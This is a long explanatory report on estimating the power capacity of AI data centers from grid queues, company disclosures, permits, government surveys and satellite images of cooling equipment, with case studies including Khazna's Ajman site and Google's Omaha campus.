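The figure of about 1% doesn't show what share of requests will eventually be built, because it counts requests that are too recent to have failed. About half of the megawatts in the April queue had arrived since November, and some of the projects aren't due until 2033. The anonymous website lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* nevertheless calls a similar ratio, 0.9%, a "funnel from request to reality". A fair completion rate would follow only the projects whose requested start dates have passed. ERCOT considered calculating something like this, which it called a realization rate, but recommended planning around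 better-vetted projects instead.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have calculated the completion rate for power plants, which wait in a separate queue from data centers. Only 13% of the plants that applied between 2000 and 2020 were built, according to Nexithon Technologies. Data centers may do better, since they are quicker to build and some have tenants waiting, but I would be surprised if their rate were anywhere near 100%.

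ERCOT's figure of 5,900 MW "operating" is the sum of the highest demand each site has ever reached. In its March update, ERCOT also added up each site's peak within a single month and got 3,883 MW, or 43% of the 9,042 MW approved by then. (The slide dates that month to March 2025, although the presentation is from March 2026.) Some of the gap comes from buildings that are still filling up. Some probably comes from cryptocurrency mines, which ERCOT counts in the same category and which often shut down when electricity is expensive. The monthly figure therefore probably understates the capacity in place, while the approved figure overstates it.

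Duplicate applications, like those for the invented site, explain part of the queue's length, and speculation explains more. Land is worth far more with a promised grid connection, so a developer can profit from a place in the queue without having a tenant. James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, told investors that speculation by developers had inflated queues across the country, "especially in ERCOT" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His admission is more credible because Vistra gains when investors expect high demand for electricity.

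Genuine projects are also delayed. ERCOT received 225 requests in 2025 through a process designed for 40 to 50, ABC13 reports, and its studies quickly went out of date as new projects applied nearby. Thomas found that many Texas developers now propose opening dates between 2028 and 2030 or later. An analyst who copies the schedule from an old request will count the project's megawatts too early.

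PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC, has no comparable public queue for data centers. Developers there apply to their local utility, and each utility gives PJM its expected large loads for the annual forecast. In the January 2026 forecast, the summer peak rises from about 156,000 MW to about 222,000 MW by 2036. This increase of 66,000 MW is far smaller than the Texas queue, but that doesn't show that Texas will build more, because the utilities and PJM have already discounted the requests behind the forecast.

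The best evidence on PJM's requests comes from AEP Ohio. The utility stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023, when it expected 30,000 MW of additional load, and resumed in July 2025 under the tariff with the 85% minimum payment. It later reported that only about 13,000 MW of requests remained. More than half of the demand disappeared once developers had to commit money, although some of them may have gone elsewhere because of the wait.

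### Rules that filter the requests

Texas has gone furthest in trying to separate serious projects from speculative ones. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, imposed disclosure and curtailment duties on loads of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Developers must now tell the utility about any "substantially similar" requests they have made, their progress on permits, their backup generators and their plans for buying power. A proposed state rule would add a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per MW, according to Compute Law Blog. A speculator would have to pay $50 million to hold a place for a 1,000 MW campus, but the fee would be minor for a developer with a tenant, since Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10–12 million per MW each year.

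In June 2026, the state's utility commission also approved a new study process. ERCOT had been studying projects one by one, which stopped working when each result depended on neighboring projects. It will now study them together, starting with a group called Batch Zero, and tell each developer how many megawatts it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. These allocations should be much more useful to analysts than the requests, because they will reflect what the grid can supply. The results are due in April 2027, though ERCOT has warned that the date may change.

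The entry requirements removed more than half of the 498,000 MW in Vegas's figures. Of that total, 274,000 MW had no qualifying study, and another 20,000 MW dropped out because the developers hadn't submitted a technical model of how the site would behave on the grid. About 205,000 MW remained eligible. Of this, 65,000 MW counted as base load, which ERCOT takes as given in its study, and 114,000 MW would compete for the remaining capacity. ERCOT hadn't yet classified the other 25,000 MW. Even the eligible projects add up to more than twice the grid's record demand, so treating them as a forecast would be a mistake.

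About 45,000 MW of the requests at Oncor went into Batch Zero. According to Nexithon Technologies, ERCOT provisionally classed 24,000 MW of this as base load, including 10,000 MW "already energized". The 10,000 MW figure is surprisingly high, since ERCOT had seen only 5,900 MW operating in the whole state in April. It probably includes the full planned demand of every site that has started drawing any power.

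Texas paused only some data center approvals in August 2026. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections. ERCOT responded by halting the Batch Zero study and withholding final approval to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The 17 sites described above, totaling 6,608 MW, were waiting for that final approval. Sites already running could continue, and the pause didn't cover other industries or data centers below 75 MW.

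Part of the process has restarted. On September 3, ERCOT told utilities how it had provisionally classified their projects, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). But the first large data centers won't move forward until mid-December, as Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports. ERCOT's findings are due on December 10, a week before the commission meets. Until then, a building can be complete and full of chips but still waiting for grid power, so estimating its start date from construction photographs would give a date months too early.

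The audit could produce excellent data on individual sites, but outsiders will see little of it. Developers may have to support their claims with purchase orders, delivery schedules and binding contracts with the customers who will use the power, and ERCOT plans to inspect some sites in person. But according to lli-radar, ERCOT's rules allow it to publish the queue only as total megawatts, and its slides merge any category with fewer than five customers. Only a confidential version of one of the December reports will identify the developers who didn't respond. The totals should improve, but analysts still won't have a list of sites.

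Federal rules will matter more in PJM than in Texas, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has no jurisdiction over most of the Texas grid. In October 2025, the energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission system. FERC had issued an order on large-load connections by early July 2026, when Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* was collecting commentary on it.

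Maryland now gives top priority in its studies to large customers who agree to reduce their demand when asked and to invest in new resources. Amazon has urged Virginia to offer a similar fast track to companies that pay for their own grid equipment, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More*. Where such rules apply, later applicants can overtake earlier ones, so the date of a request will be a worse guide to when a site gets power.

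### Sites with their own power plants

All of these records measure power from the grid. A site with its own generators can use more power than its substation can carry, so the upper limit on its power use is the substation's capacity plus the generators' capacity. As with the turbines at Colossus 1, actual use may be well below that total.

Estimates that leave out the generators can be far too low. xAI used mobile gas generators to switch on its first chips at Colossus 1 by early September 2024, according to Thomas. The 8 MW substation could have powered fewer than 800 of the eight-chip H100 servers described earlier, or about 6,300 chips, even if none of the power went to cooling. xAI said it was installing 100,000 chips, so an estimate based on that substation alone would have been too low by a factor of about 16.

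Some sites may not appear in grid records. The American Public Power Association notes that a Texas data center with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process. The Texas queue can therefore omit a data center that is running, even though it can also include thousands of megawatts that nobody will build.

To fill this gap, analysts look for gas-turbine orders and air permits. An order shows that a company has committed money, but not necessarily where the equipment will go. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova totaling nearly 1,000 MW. Ten turbines totaling 360 MW were in place at Abilene by January 2026, and Thomas expects Crusoe to install more at Abilene "or other sites". Crusoe has also ordered 1,210 MW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that has never sold a power plant, with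 the first deliveries due in 2027. Counting all of these turbines toward Abilene would greatly overstate the site's power. An air permit is tied to a location, but it can leave out temporary turbines, as in Memphis.

Most of the planned behind-the-meter power is still on paper. Thomas sorted the 59 projects by the status of their power plants in mid-2026:

| Status of the power plant | Projects | MW |
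|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 |

Colossus 1 and 2 account for 1,498 MW of the operating capacity, Abilene for 360 MW and a Vantage data center in Virginia for the remaining 132 MW. These figures can go out of date within weeks. Thomas used satellite images from May, and the Colossus figure is already below the regulators' July count for the Southaven plant alone.

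Thomas also writes of roughly 7,800 MW "under construction" for 2027, about seven times the figure in the table. The larger number includes every project where work on the data center has begun, even if work on the power plant hasn't. At Stargate's Project Frontier in Texas, for example, five buildings were going up while the generators weren't yet visible in satellite images. Combining the two figures would mean counting power plants that don't exist yet.

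Adding the 59 projects to the grid queues can count the same data center twice, because many developers want their own power only until a grid connection is ready.

Thomas expects 2,800 to 3,200 MW of behind-the-meter power to be operating by the end of 2026, and 5,000 to 13,000 MW by the end of 2027. The range is wide mainly because of permits. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with 300 MW of computing capacity in nine stages, seven of which depend on a gas plant at the site starting up in 2026. Nebius has struggled to get the plant's air permit, so a count based on the contract could include computing capacity that has no power.

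## What do companies disclose, and what do they keep secret?

The owner of a data center knows most of what outsiders try to reconstruct from permits and utility filings, including how much power the site can draw, which chips it holds and when each hall started up. Companies publish some of this information when it helps them raise money, attract tenants or please a government. These statements can be the most precise evidence about a site, though they can also portray it more favorably than any other source.

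### Which statements to trust

How far to trust a company statement depends mostly on what the company stands to lose if it is wrong. This is a rough ranking, with the most reliable kind first:

| Kind of statement | What it often gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | Contracts, spending, sometimes megawatts by site | Large companies rarely have to mention a single site |
| Earnings call | Company-wide capacity, changes of plan | Round numbers, loosely defined |
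| Developer's investor presentation | Megawatts and dates for each phase | The dates are targets |
| Impact report | Power and chips at a few showcase sites | Comes out once a year |
| Press release | Planned capacity, construction milestones | Written for publicity |
| Executive's post | Chip counts and start-up dates, often before anyone else | Few definitions and no supporting detail |

Companies with publicly traded shares must submit reports, called securities filings, to a regulator. In the United States, investors can sue over a materially false statement in a filing, so lawyers check the wording closely. However, the law protects most forecasts if the company includes adequate warnings. A filing is therefore better evidence of what a company has already built or signed than of when its next building will open.

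A company has to disclose only what matters to its investors. A 100 MW building may be most of a small developer's business but only a detail for Amazon, so outsiders can know more about a small developer's campus than about a far larger one owned by Amazon. Cleanview found the filings and investor presentations of "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, especially useful because they often gave the exact megawatts and timing of each phase. The developer Applied Digital, for example, described the phases of its Polaris Forge 1 campus in North Dakota.

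One company's filing can also reveal another company's spending. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, receives $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic for computing under a contract that runs to May 2029. This became public through SpaceX's IPO filing, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

Impact reports have less legal force than filings, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its power use in a report about its effect on the environment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Crusoe, whose 2024 impact report included the power capacity and number of chips at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas. Contractors sometimes reveal information too, as when the construction company Mortenson described its work on Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana.

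Executives' posts are at the bottom of the table, but analysts still need them. Epoch AI uses Musk's posts about the two Colossus data centers because they contain details the company hadn't published elsewhere. A two-sentence post, though, may not make clear whether the chips are running, installed or only on order.

These sources provide little information about actual electricity use. Most big cloud companies publish one total for the whole organization. Maksimov (2026) points out in *Information Is Power* that Amazon's total could combine data centers with grocery stores and warehouses. Masanet and colleagues, whom Maksimov cites, examined 13 major operators of AI data centers in 2024. They found that only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately, and only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used.

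### Words that can mean several things

Even an accurate figure can mislead if the company doesn't define it. "Compute power" usually means server power. The invented site from the first section has 63 MW of server power and 100 MW of facility power. An analyst who mistook the 63 MW for facility power would estimate 37% too few chips. Mistaking the 100 MW for compute power would give an estimate 60% too high.

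The meaning of "contracted" depends on who is using the word. A utility means power it has agreed to supply, while a landlord may mean space it has leased to tenants. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported about 590 MW of "active" power and 2,900 MW of "contracted" power. Treating the contracted power as active would have made the company look almost five times as large as it was. Even after a site opens, it can use much less power than it has reserved. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites research by the Dutch think tank Leitmotiv, which found that data centers in the Netherlands use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved.

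"Delivered" can refer to chips that have reached a warehouse or to a building that a landlord has handed to its tenant, and neither has to be running. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them. "Live" is somewhat more informative, since it implies that at least some computers are on. But a developer could switch on one hall of a 100 MW site and announce that its 100 MW data center was live.

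Chip counts are also ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, and its NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. A phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could therefore mean 50,000 GPUs, 100,000 GPUs if it counts superchips, or 3.6 million if it counts racks. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000 GPUs.

Journalists can add to the confusion. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the first two buildings of a huge project in Abu Dhabi were complete, under a headline saying that they would "generate" 200 megawatts (MW). Data centers use electricity, so the headline presumably meant that the buildings could draw 200 MW. "Complete" also did not mean ready for use. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported that the developer was only beginning to commission the campus, which means testing the power and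 cooling before customers use them.

### Khazna's data center in Ajman

Khazna Data Centers, the developer of that campus, also built the site that most clearly shows how press releases can be wrong. In October 2024, Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates of the UAE. It would be the company's largest facility, with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Cabral (2024), in *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre*, reported that Khazna expected it to be operational by the third quarter of 2025.

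The announcement also gave a construction time of 15 months, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Fifteen months from October 2024 would end in January 2026, so the two statements agree only if the 15 months began around the middle of 2024. This is possible because a satellite image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards at the site. Either way, the schedule was ambitious, since the federation puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months.

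Khazna's first claim about construction was accurate. The company said in mid-October that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from October 14 shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. A sharper image from a month later shows that the strip was the start of a road.

The next claim was much more doubtful. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part. Later images are stronger evidence, because the builders could in principle have done a lot in 18 days. On May 28, more than a month after the announcement, they were still working on the base. The metal frame seems to have neared completion only around late August, when part of the eastern end still had no frame.

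The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", such as parts that weren't yet visible at the site. For instance, the company might have counted steel that a factory had finished but not shipped. That would make the statement defensible, but almost any reader would have taken it to mean the frame was standing.

Checking the claim against other publications wouldn't have helped. TradeArabia and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* both reported that the steel was complete, but they were repeating the same company statement and so count as a single source.

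The April statement also said that the "initial project phase" was due for completion in December 2026, about 15 months later than the September 2025 date by which Khazna had promised an operational data center. It did not mention the earlier date. In October 2025, S&amp;P Global (2025) expected the site to become operational in the second half of 2026.

The revised date seems to have held. Nagraj reported on December 8, 2026, that Khazna was set to deliver the Ajman site, and MEED wrote the next day that the company was preparing to hand it over. December 2026 is 26 months after the announcement, well within the normal range for the UAE. An analyst using the industry average instead of the first date Khazna gave, in October 2024, would have come much closer.

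However, Khazna is a wholesale provider, which builds data centers for other companies to fill. Unless the tenant has already installed its chips, the site could have no operational capacity on the day Khazna hands it over.

The 100 MW figure was more stable than the date, but it took longer to interpret because it could have meant IT power or the power of the whole facility. S&P Global describes the 5 MW per hall as IT capacity, as does the Uptime Institute, an industry body that certified the design, in Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*. The certificate covers the design documents, so it isn't evidence that the building exists. With 100 MW of IT power, the whole facility could draw about 140 MW, using the ratio of facility power to IT power that Epoch AI normally assumes for such companies. Anyone who took the 100 MW as facility power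 would have estimated only 71 MW for the computers.

### How companies keep figures out of public records

Companies leave some figures out of press releases and also try to keep them out of public records, most directly by claiming they are trade secrets. Public-records laws usually let an agency withhold commercially valuable information, so a company can submit a complete permit application and ask the regulator to black out parts of the public copy. Business Insider found 19 permits in 10 states with the generator capacity wholly or partly redacted, and 12 of them were Google's.

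Nineteen permits make little difference to a national estimate that covers more than a thousand data centers. They matter more for estimates of AI compute, because Google is one of the largest owners of AI chips. Google has been unusually secretive about individual sites but relatively open about the company as a whole. It was the only operator in Masanet and colleagues' review to disclose the electricity use of its AI hardware.

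The legal basis for these redactions is debatable. The federal Clean Air Act lets companies keep trade secrets confidential, except for emission data, which must be public. Outsiders need to know a generator's size to check how much it could emit, so there is a good argument that regulators should release it, even though size isn't itself an emission.

Public bodies sometimes resist disclosure too. According to Business Insider, two Colorado utilities sued to block the release of water records and lost. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from a newspaper, then gave up in 2022. The figures showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. A refusal therefore isn't always final, but few researchers can afford a lawsuit for every site.

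Utilities can also keep parts of their supply contracts with data centers secret. In October 2025, the utility DTE Electric asked Michigan's public service commission to approve contracts for a data center of about 1,400 MW in Saline Township, part of OpenAI's Stargate project. The total load was public, but DTE had redacted large parts of the contracts and wanted approval without a full hearing. The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected that outsiders couldn't check DTE's claim that other customers would be protected from the costs. The commission approved the contracts that December, with conditions, and Nessel challenged the decision.

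The schedule is often the most useful part of such a contract for estimating computing capacity. A reader can infer little from a total of 1,400 MW about how much power the site can use in its first year, or how much the customer must pay for if it cancels. Securities filings have a similar gap. Companies often have to attach important contracts, but US rules let them redact terms that aren't material and that they treat as private.

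Developers ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project, while there is still little public record of it. The officials may then be unable to tell residents who is coming or how much power the site needs. Developers also use shell companies to keep the owner's name out of public records. Cleanview found that Meta was behind a company called Wildcat LLC, for example, and says developers often use such names for as long as they can. Analysts can sometimes identify the real owner from a signature, an address or the design of the buildings.

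The user of the computers can be harder to identify than the owner. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement at a given site is often secret. Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may therefore not show which company uses it.

### A number that disappeared

SpaceX is a rare example of a company removing a figure before publication. According to Morningstar, the research firm PitchBook saw an earlier draft of SpaceX's filing, which said that the first two clusters at Colossus 2 had cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build. The final version left this out. Morningstar calls the cost roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark and calculates that, with Anthropic's payments, SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month.

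That calculation is almost certainly too optimistic, because the $2.7 million probably doesn't include the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 million per megawatt of IT power, with $12 million for the building, land and utilities and $26 million for servers and networks. The deleted figure is about a quarter of the $12 million, which matches Morningstar's "fourfold". If SpaceX paid the usual price for its servers, its total cost per megawatt would be more than ten times the deleted figure, and the payback would take most of a year.

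Morningstar gives no reason for the deletion. SpaceX may have thought the number would help competitors, or it may have decided that it couldn't defend the number in a document that exposes it to lawsuits. The second possibility is a reason to give a deleted figure less weight than one that stayed in the final filing.

### The case for secrecy, and the replies

Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A landowner who learns that the buyer is Meta will ask for a higher price, and a supplier who knows that a project is running late may do the same. Competitors could use a schedule of new capacity to guess when a company will be able to train a larger model or cut its prices. Detailed plans of the electrical equipment could also help a saboteur.

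These reasons don't all justify the same amount of secrecy. The bargaining argument is strong until a company has bought its land and signed its power contract, but much weaker afterward. Security is a better reason to withhold wiring diagrams than a site's total megawatts, which reveal little about where to attack. Competing cloud companies already buy estimates of each other's capacity from firms like SemiAnalysis, so redacting a permit may do more to keep the figure from local residents than from competitors.

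Companies also differ in what they treat as sensitive. Cleanview found that some hide their identity, while others advertise a 1,000 MW data center on their websites to attract a tenant.

Communities mainly object that they have to judge a project without knowing what burdens it will place on them. Eugene Vindman, a member of Congress from Virginia, said residents "deserve to know who is building data centers in their communities" (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). His bill would make companies disclose whether they had signed non-disclosure agreements with public officials.

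Grid regulators need the information to keep the power supply reliable. Maksimov describes an incident in Virginia in which 60 data centers simultaneously switched to their own generators after a voltage disturbance, and operators had to cut power-plant output urgently to avoid wider outages. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about such loads, and the first action it urged was collecting detailed information about them. Maksimov argues that without facility-level data, grid operators have to plan too cautiously, which raises costs for everyone.

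Regulators can have this information without the public seeing it, so the grid argument is a stronger reason for compulsory reporting than for publication. Researchers estimating AI computing need published figures, but the reporting schemes have so far published less than these researchers hoped.

### What governments collect

The European Union already collects the figures that analysts most want. Since 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power have had to report that power, their energy and water use, and several other measures to a European database every year, with exceptions for uses such as defense. An analyst with access could look up each site's IT power instead of estimating it from generators and cooling units.

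But the European Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for this. The Commission adopted their wording almost verbatim, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. Researchers get only national summaries, which, for a country with many data centers, don't show the figures for any one site or how much of the capacity is for AI.

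The rule may not last. According to IViR's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret*, legal scholar Kristina Irion concluded that this "sweeping presumption of confidentiality" breaks EU law and that officials should decide case by case what to keep confidential. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, reported that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause.

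The United States is several years behind. The pilot surveys that EIA (2026) announced in March asked each of the 196 companies about at least one data center, so a company with 50 could describe only one. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics, servers and cooling. EIA explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that answers were voluntary because it ran the pilots under a general approval that doesn't allow it to require them.

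The agency has reason to be careful about forcing companies to provide data, because in 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, then halted the survey after the industry sued. Kearney quotes the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, calling the new pilots "a data exploration exercise". In a letter published by Senator Warren's office, she and Senator Josh Hawley urged the agency to run the mandatory survey it now plans, and argued that a 1974 law already lets it demand data from major energy users.

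On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed a permanent survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every American data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about nine hours to prepare. The notice doesn't specify whether answering would be compulsory. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the first survey, later in 2027, would collect data for 2026.

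Even if every operator answers, outsiders won't get a list of sites, because the agency would collect the answers under a confidentiality law and publish only totals. Those measured totals would be useful for checking national estimates like the 192 TWh from Smith and colleagues, but much less useful for settling a disagreement about a single campus. They would also cover data centers of every kind, so an AI estimate would still depend on assumptions about how many of them run AI.

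A change to an older form could reveal more. On December 1, Congress passed an affordability and jobs bill that requires the agency to add computing sites to Form 861, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Utilities already fill in Form 861 every year, and the agency publishes results for each utility. If it does the same for computing, the total for a small utility with one large data center would be close to the site's own figure, and the agency might withhold such totals for that reason.

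*PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the grid operator PJM proposed a registry of large power users, whose supply could be cut during shortages. Federal regulators have since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more for the registry, according to 商傳媒. NERC has also proposed reliability standards for computing loads of that size on high-voltage lines.

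The Department of Energy wants PJM to go further and track whether each project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled, according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. That record would provide a completion rate, which the Texas queue lacks. PJM could publish it without naming customers and still improve forecasts considerably.

State laws have made little additional information public. Developers send their disclosures under Texas's Senate Bill 6 to their utility, and the public sees only totals. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use.

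The most far-reaching proposal is Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, which would require the Energy Information Administration to publish the ownership, energy use and water use of existing and proposed data centers. Companies that don't report or that give misleading information could be fined up to $1 million a day. Vindman introduced the bill at the end of October 2026, so for now it is only an example of what a public register might contain.

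### Private trackers have secrets too

Official databases contain so little that many people rely on commercial trackers, whose figures are also proprietary. A subscriber to SemiAnalysis's model can see the estimate for a site, but other researchers can't check which permit or image it came from. They also can't easily find out how often the firm's past forecasts were wrong, because they would need old copies of the workbook.

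The estimates may still be good, because a firm whose clients make large investments has a strong incentive to be right and can afford more satellite images than most academics. Free alternatives aren't necessarily better. The Federation of American Scientists found that public listings such as Data Center Map and Baxtel vary in completeness and accuracy.

Trackers also learn about sites from each other. Epoch AI first heard of the Goodnight data center in Texas from Aterio, another data provider, and uses third-party databases to find other sites. It then examines the images and documents itself, so its capacity estimates can still be independent. But if two trackers list the same planned site, one may have copied it from the other, or both may have copied it from the developer's press release.

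## What can satellite images add to the documents?

Analysts can estimate a data center's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images when no public document gives a figure. The images can also show whether the buildings, generators and cooling towers in a permit exist yet. Epoch AI's older database of computing clusters relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports. For the database it launched in 2025, Epoch AI added images and permits to check capacity and construction itself.

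### What is visible at each resolution

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Smaller features need finer images:

| Resolution | Where the images come from | What an analyst can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, a European satellite program with free images | Cleared land, new roads, outlines of large buildings |
| 3.5 m | The sharpest commercial thermal satellites | Which parts of a site are warm |
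| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Substations, turbines, rows of generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm or finer | The best commercial satellites, aerial photographs | The number of fans on each cooling unit |
| A few centimeters | Drones and low-flying aircraft | The exact type of cooling equipment |

Counting fans requires sharp images because some fans are small. A large cooling tower may have fans 5.5 meters across, which would be 11 pixels wide at 50 cm per pixel. A fan on an air-cooled chiller may be only about 90 cm across, which would be less than two pixels wide at that resolution but three at 30 cm per pixel, just enough to count.

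The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for sharp images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image of one site can cost thousands of dollars. Google Earth shows sharp images for free, but the user can't choose the date. Sentinel-2 images are blurry but frequent, so it makes sense to use them to monitor a site and buy a sharp image when something changes.

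Images are much better for studying a known site than for finding a new one. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and then read that some were in Madison County, which saved its researchers from searching the whole state. They looked there for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings, and identified them by comparing them with an Amazon data center in Indiana. A data hall also looks a lot like a warehouse from above. The best signs of a data hall are cooling units, generators and a substation next to the building. If only trucks and loading bays surround it, it is probably a warehouse.

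### Checking what exists

A permit lists equipment that a developer may install, and an image shows how much of it has arrived. An October 2025 image of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, showed all the backup generators in place at the third building, though workers were still installing them. Only two of the building's cooling towers had fans. By mid-May 2026, the building was almost complete, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

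The same images showed cleared but empty land beside it. Epoch AI expects Google to put a fourth and fifth building there because the land has enough room for them. Those two buildings account for 158 MW of the 395 MW of IT power that Epoch AI projects for the site in 2028. Cleared land is evidence of a plan, but much weaker evidence than a foundation. In Wisconsin, work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center paused in January 2025.

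Images can also confirm an inference from documents. The utility's figures for Colossus 1, described earlier, implied a third substation of about 150 MW. An image from October 2025 shows one, roughly the same size as its 150 MW neighbor. The Federation of American Scientists treats this as a fairly accurate capacity estimate from imagery, but it is a weak test of whether imagery can reveal capacity, because the utility had already announced in May that it was building a substation to supply another 150 MW.

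Equipment near a data center doesn't always belong to it. A substation next door may serve a factory, and a site's main power plant may be miles away.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, so its cooling capacity gives a rough idea of how much power it can use. Epoch AI bases a multi-step calculation on this relationship.

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, usually air-cooled chillers or evaporative cooling towers, then counts the units and the fans on each. At Stargate's site in Abilene, for example, the chillers have 24 fans each. The analyst may also measure the fans' width and each unit's floor space.

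Next, the analyst estimates how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to data, to relate these visible features to cooling capacity. Chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas. Two more formulas then give the power of the site:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

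Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling equipment must remove along with the heat from the computers. Epoch AI's methodology gives no value for this overhead, but it puts cooling capacity between IT power and facility power, so the overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI starts from its usual peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4, although air cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling and so tends to need a higher value.

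Google's Omaha site provides a rare check on the first part of this method. An aerial image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model converts this to a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers usually allow 3 gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling, which makes 48,160 tons. A cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts, so the total is about 212 MW, less than 1% above the model's figure.

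An analyst who mistakenly used the ordinary refrigeration ton, which is only about 3,517 watts, would get 169 MW, about 20% too low. The rule of 3 gallons a minute is also based on the water cooling by about 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower. If it cools less, the towers remove less heat from the same flow. The 212 MW is therefore also an estimate, though it comes from the permit and not from the image.

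The second part of the method, converting cooling capacity to IT power, does much worse at Omaha. With Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling capacity should support 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building at the site and doesn't explain the difference. If 79 MW is right, the building needs at most 95 MW of cooling, which three or four of its seven towers could provide.

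Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for future chips that use more power. The towers may also remove less heat than their nominal capacity suggests. Epoch AI notes that a unit's real capacity can be half or double the model's figure, depending on operating conditions. The close match at Omaha therefore supports only the method of estimating cooling capacity from fans. Then applying the default formulas would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two, well beyond the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI considers typical.

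### When the cooling misleads

Epoch AI's clearest mistake was at Fairwater, where its researchers took the cooling units for evaporative cooling towers. The model then gave an estimate of 1,500 MW, which they realized was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

In satellite images, cooling towers and air-cooled condensers can both look like boxes with big fans on top. But a cooling tower evaporates water, so it can remove far more heat per fan than a condenser that only blows air. At the Omaha rate of 15 MW per fan, 100 fans would give an estimate of 1,500 MW.

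The Fairwater mistake was easy to notice because it produced an absurd estimate. A misidentification that raised an estimate from 100 MW to 200 MW might have looked plausible. Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to tell them apart before counting. Epoch AI's calculations for that site range from about 200 to 500 MW. This range is consistent with the expected 300 MW, as the Federation of American Scientists says, but it is equally consistent with 210 MW or 490 MW.

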